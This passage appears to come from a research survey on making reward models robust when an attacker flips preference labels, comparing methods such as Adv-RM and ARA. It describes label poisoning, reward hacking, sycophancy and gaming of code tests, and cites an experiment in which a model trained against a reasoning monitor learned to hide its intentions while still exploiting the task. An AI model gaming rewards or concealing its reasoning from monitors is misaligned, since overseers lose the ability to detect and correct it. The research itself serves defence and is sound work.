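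The second and third cases can arise when both models learn from the same corrupt labels. For example, flipped labels might train both models to penalize safety warnings. A good answer that contains a warning may still score slightly above average with R₁ because of its other qualities. If R₂ scores it very low, Adv-RM adds it as a rejected response, which strengthens the false preference. The attacker also isn't rewarded for finding poor responses that both models overrate, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss them.

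The first and last cases have identical scores, so comparing the two models can't show which one is wrong. The second model should be trained on preferences from different annotators, not just with a different random seed. In the experiments with a gold model, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data.

Checking the second model's accuracy is not enough, because accuracy can stay high even when some labels are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Asking people to label the 1,000 new pairs would be safer, provided the manipulator doesn't control those annotators too. Human labels could also help without an attack, because on Nemotron 340B, human judges did not confirm the automatic label in about a fifth of cases.

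The problem remains even without a second reward model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate good responses with a policy trained on the preferences, steering it towards text that the reward model scores low. They generate bad responses with a policy trained on reversed preferences, steering it towards high scores. They label each response according to which policy wrote it, but both policies learn from any corrupt labels in the original data. The method also starts from the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss. After a successful attack, these can include pairs with flipped labels that the reward model has learned to predict confidently.

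The other methods depend on preference labels to different degrees:

| Method | What determines the new training signal | Effect of corrupt preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues, edits | An edited text must not outscore its original | None on the penalty itself |
| Tamber and colleagues, PGD | The recorded preference must survive a small shift | Makes a false ranking more robust |
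| ARA | Preferred responses, task checks and differences within pairs | Can mislead the Auditor |
| APRM | Rules that compare a step with a correct solution | None, if the solution is correct |

The penalty on edited text does not spread false labels, but the ordinary part of the loss still trains on them. In ARA, a flipped label swaps the preferred and rejected responses, so a real improvement may look like an exploit. The checks on positive examples limit this damage. When Beigi and colleagues shuffled the preference directions used to choose the Auditor's negative examples, sycophancy rose from 36.4% to 44.1% and gaming of code tests from 18.4% to 34.0%. Leaving the directions out raised the rates only to 38.1% and 21.7%. The researchers did not flip any labels in this test, and they state that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

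No published study appears to flip preference labels and then retrain the reward model on adversarial responses. *InfAlign* (2024) comes close. It added phrases such as "Sure" to the start of preferred responses, then tested reward models on pairs where the non-preferred response had the phrase instead. Calibrated reward models kept more of their accuracy, but the study did not change the preference labels or retrain on adversarial responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests models, including one named Poisoned-Reward-7B, on changed inputs, but its remedy adjusts the model's internal features.

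A direct test would be to flip a known set of labels and run Adv-RM twice, once with a second model trained on the same labels and once with a second model trained on labels from other annotators. Each run would then be checked for whether the policy still produced what the manipulator wanted.

### When policy and evaluator adapt to each other

Repeated retraining may also teach the policy to exploit the reward model in ways that are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and reward model can settle into a "newly obfuscated equilibrium" of reward hacking. Their survey cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that hid its intentions while it continued to exploit the task.

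Correct labels do not fully prevent reward hacking over repeated rounds of retraining. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a gold model supplied the labels. Reward hacking decreased but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium, but don't claim that training finds it. Even at an equilibrium, there may be kinds of error that neither the generator nor the reward model has learned about. Their reward model accepted solutions that applied theorems whose conditions weren't met, possibly because the generator rarely made this mistake.

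ARA avoids further mutual adaptation by freezing the Auditor before training the final policy. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to remain reliable because it faced stronger evasion from the Hacker than it would from an ordinary policy. But the final policy gamed code tests far more often than the model did before reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues recommend either training the evaluator against the policy's exploits or anchoring both the evaluator and the policy to human preferences from outside the loop. The second remedy depends on honest annotators, because a manipulator who controls some of them gets another chance to corrupt the reward model with every new round of labels.
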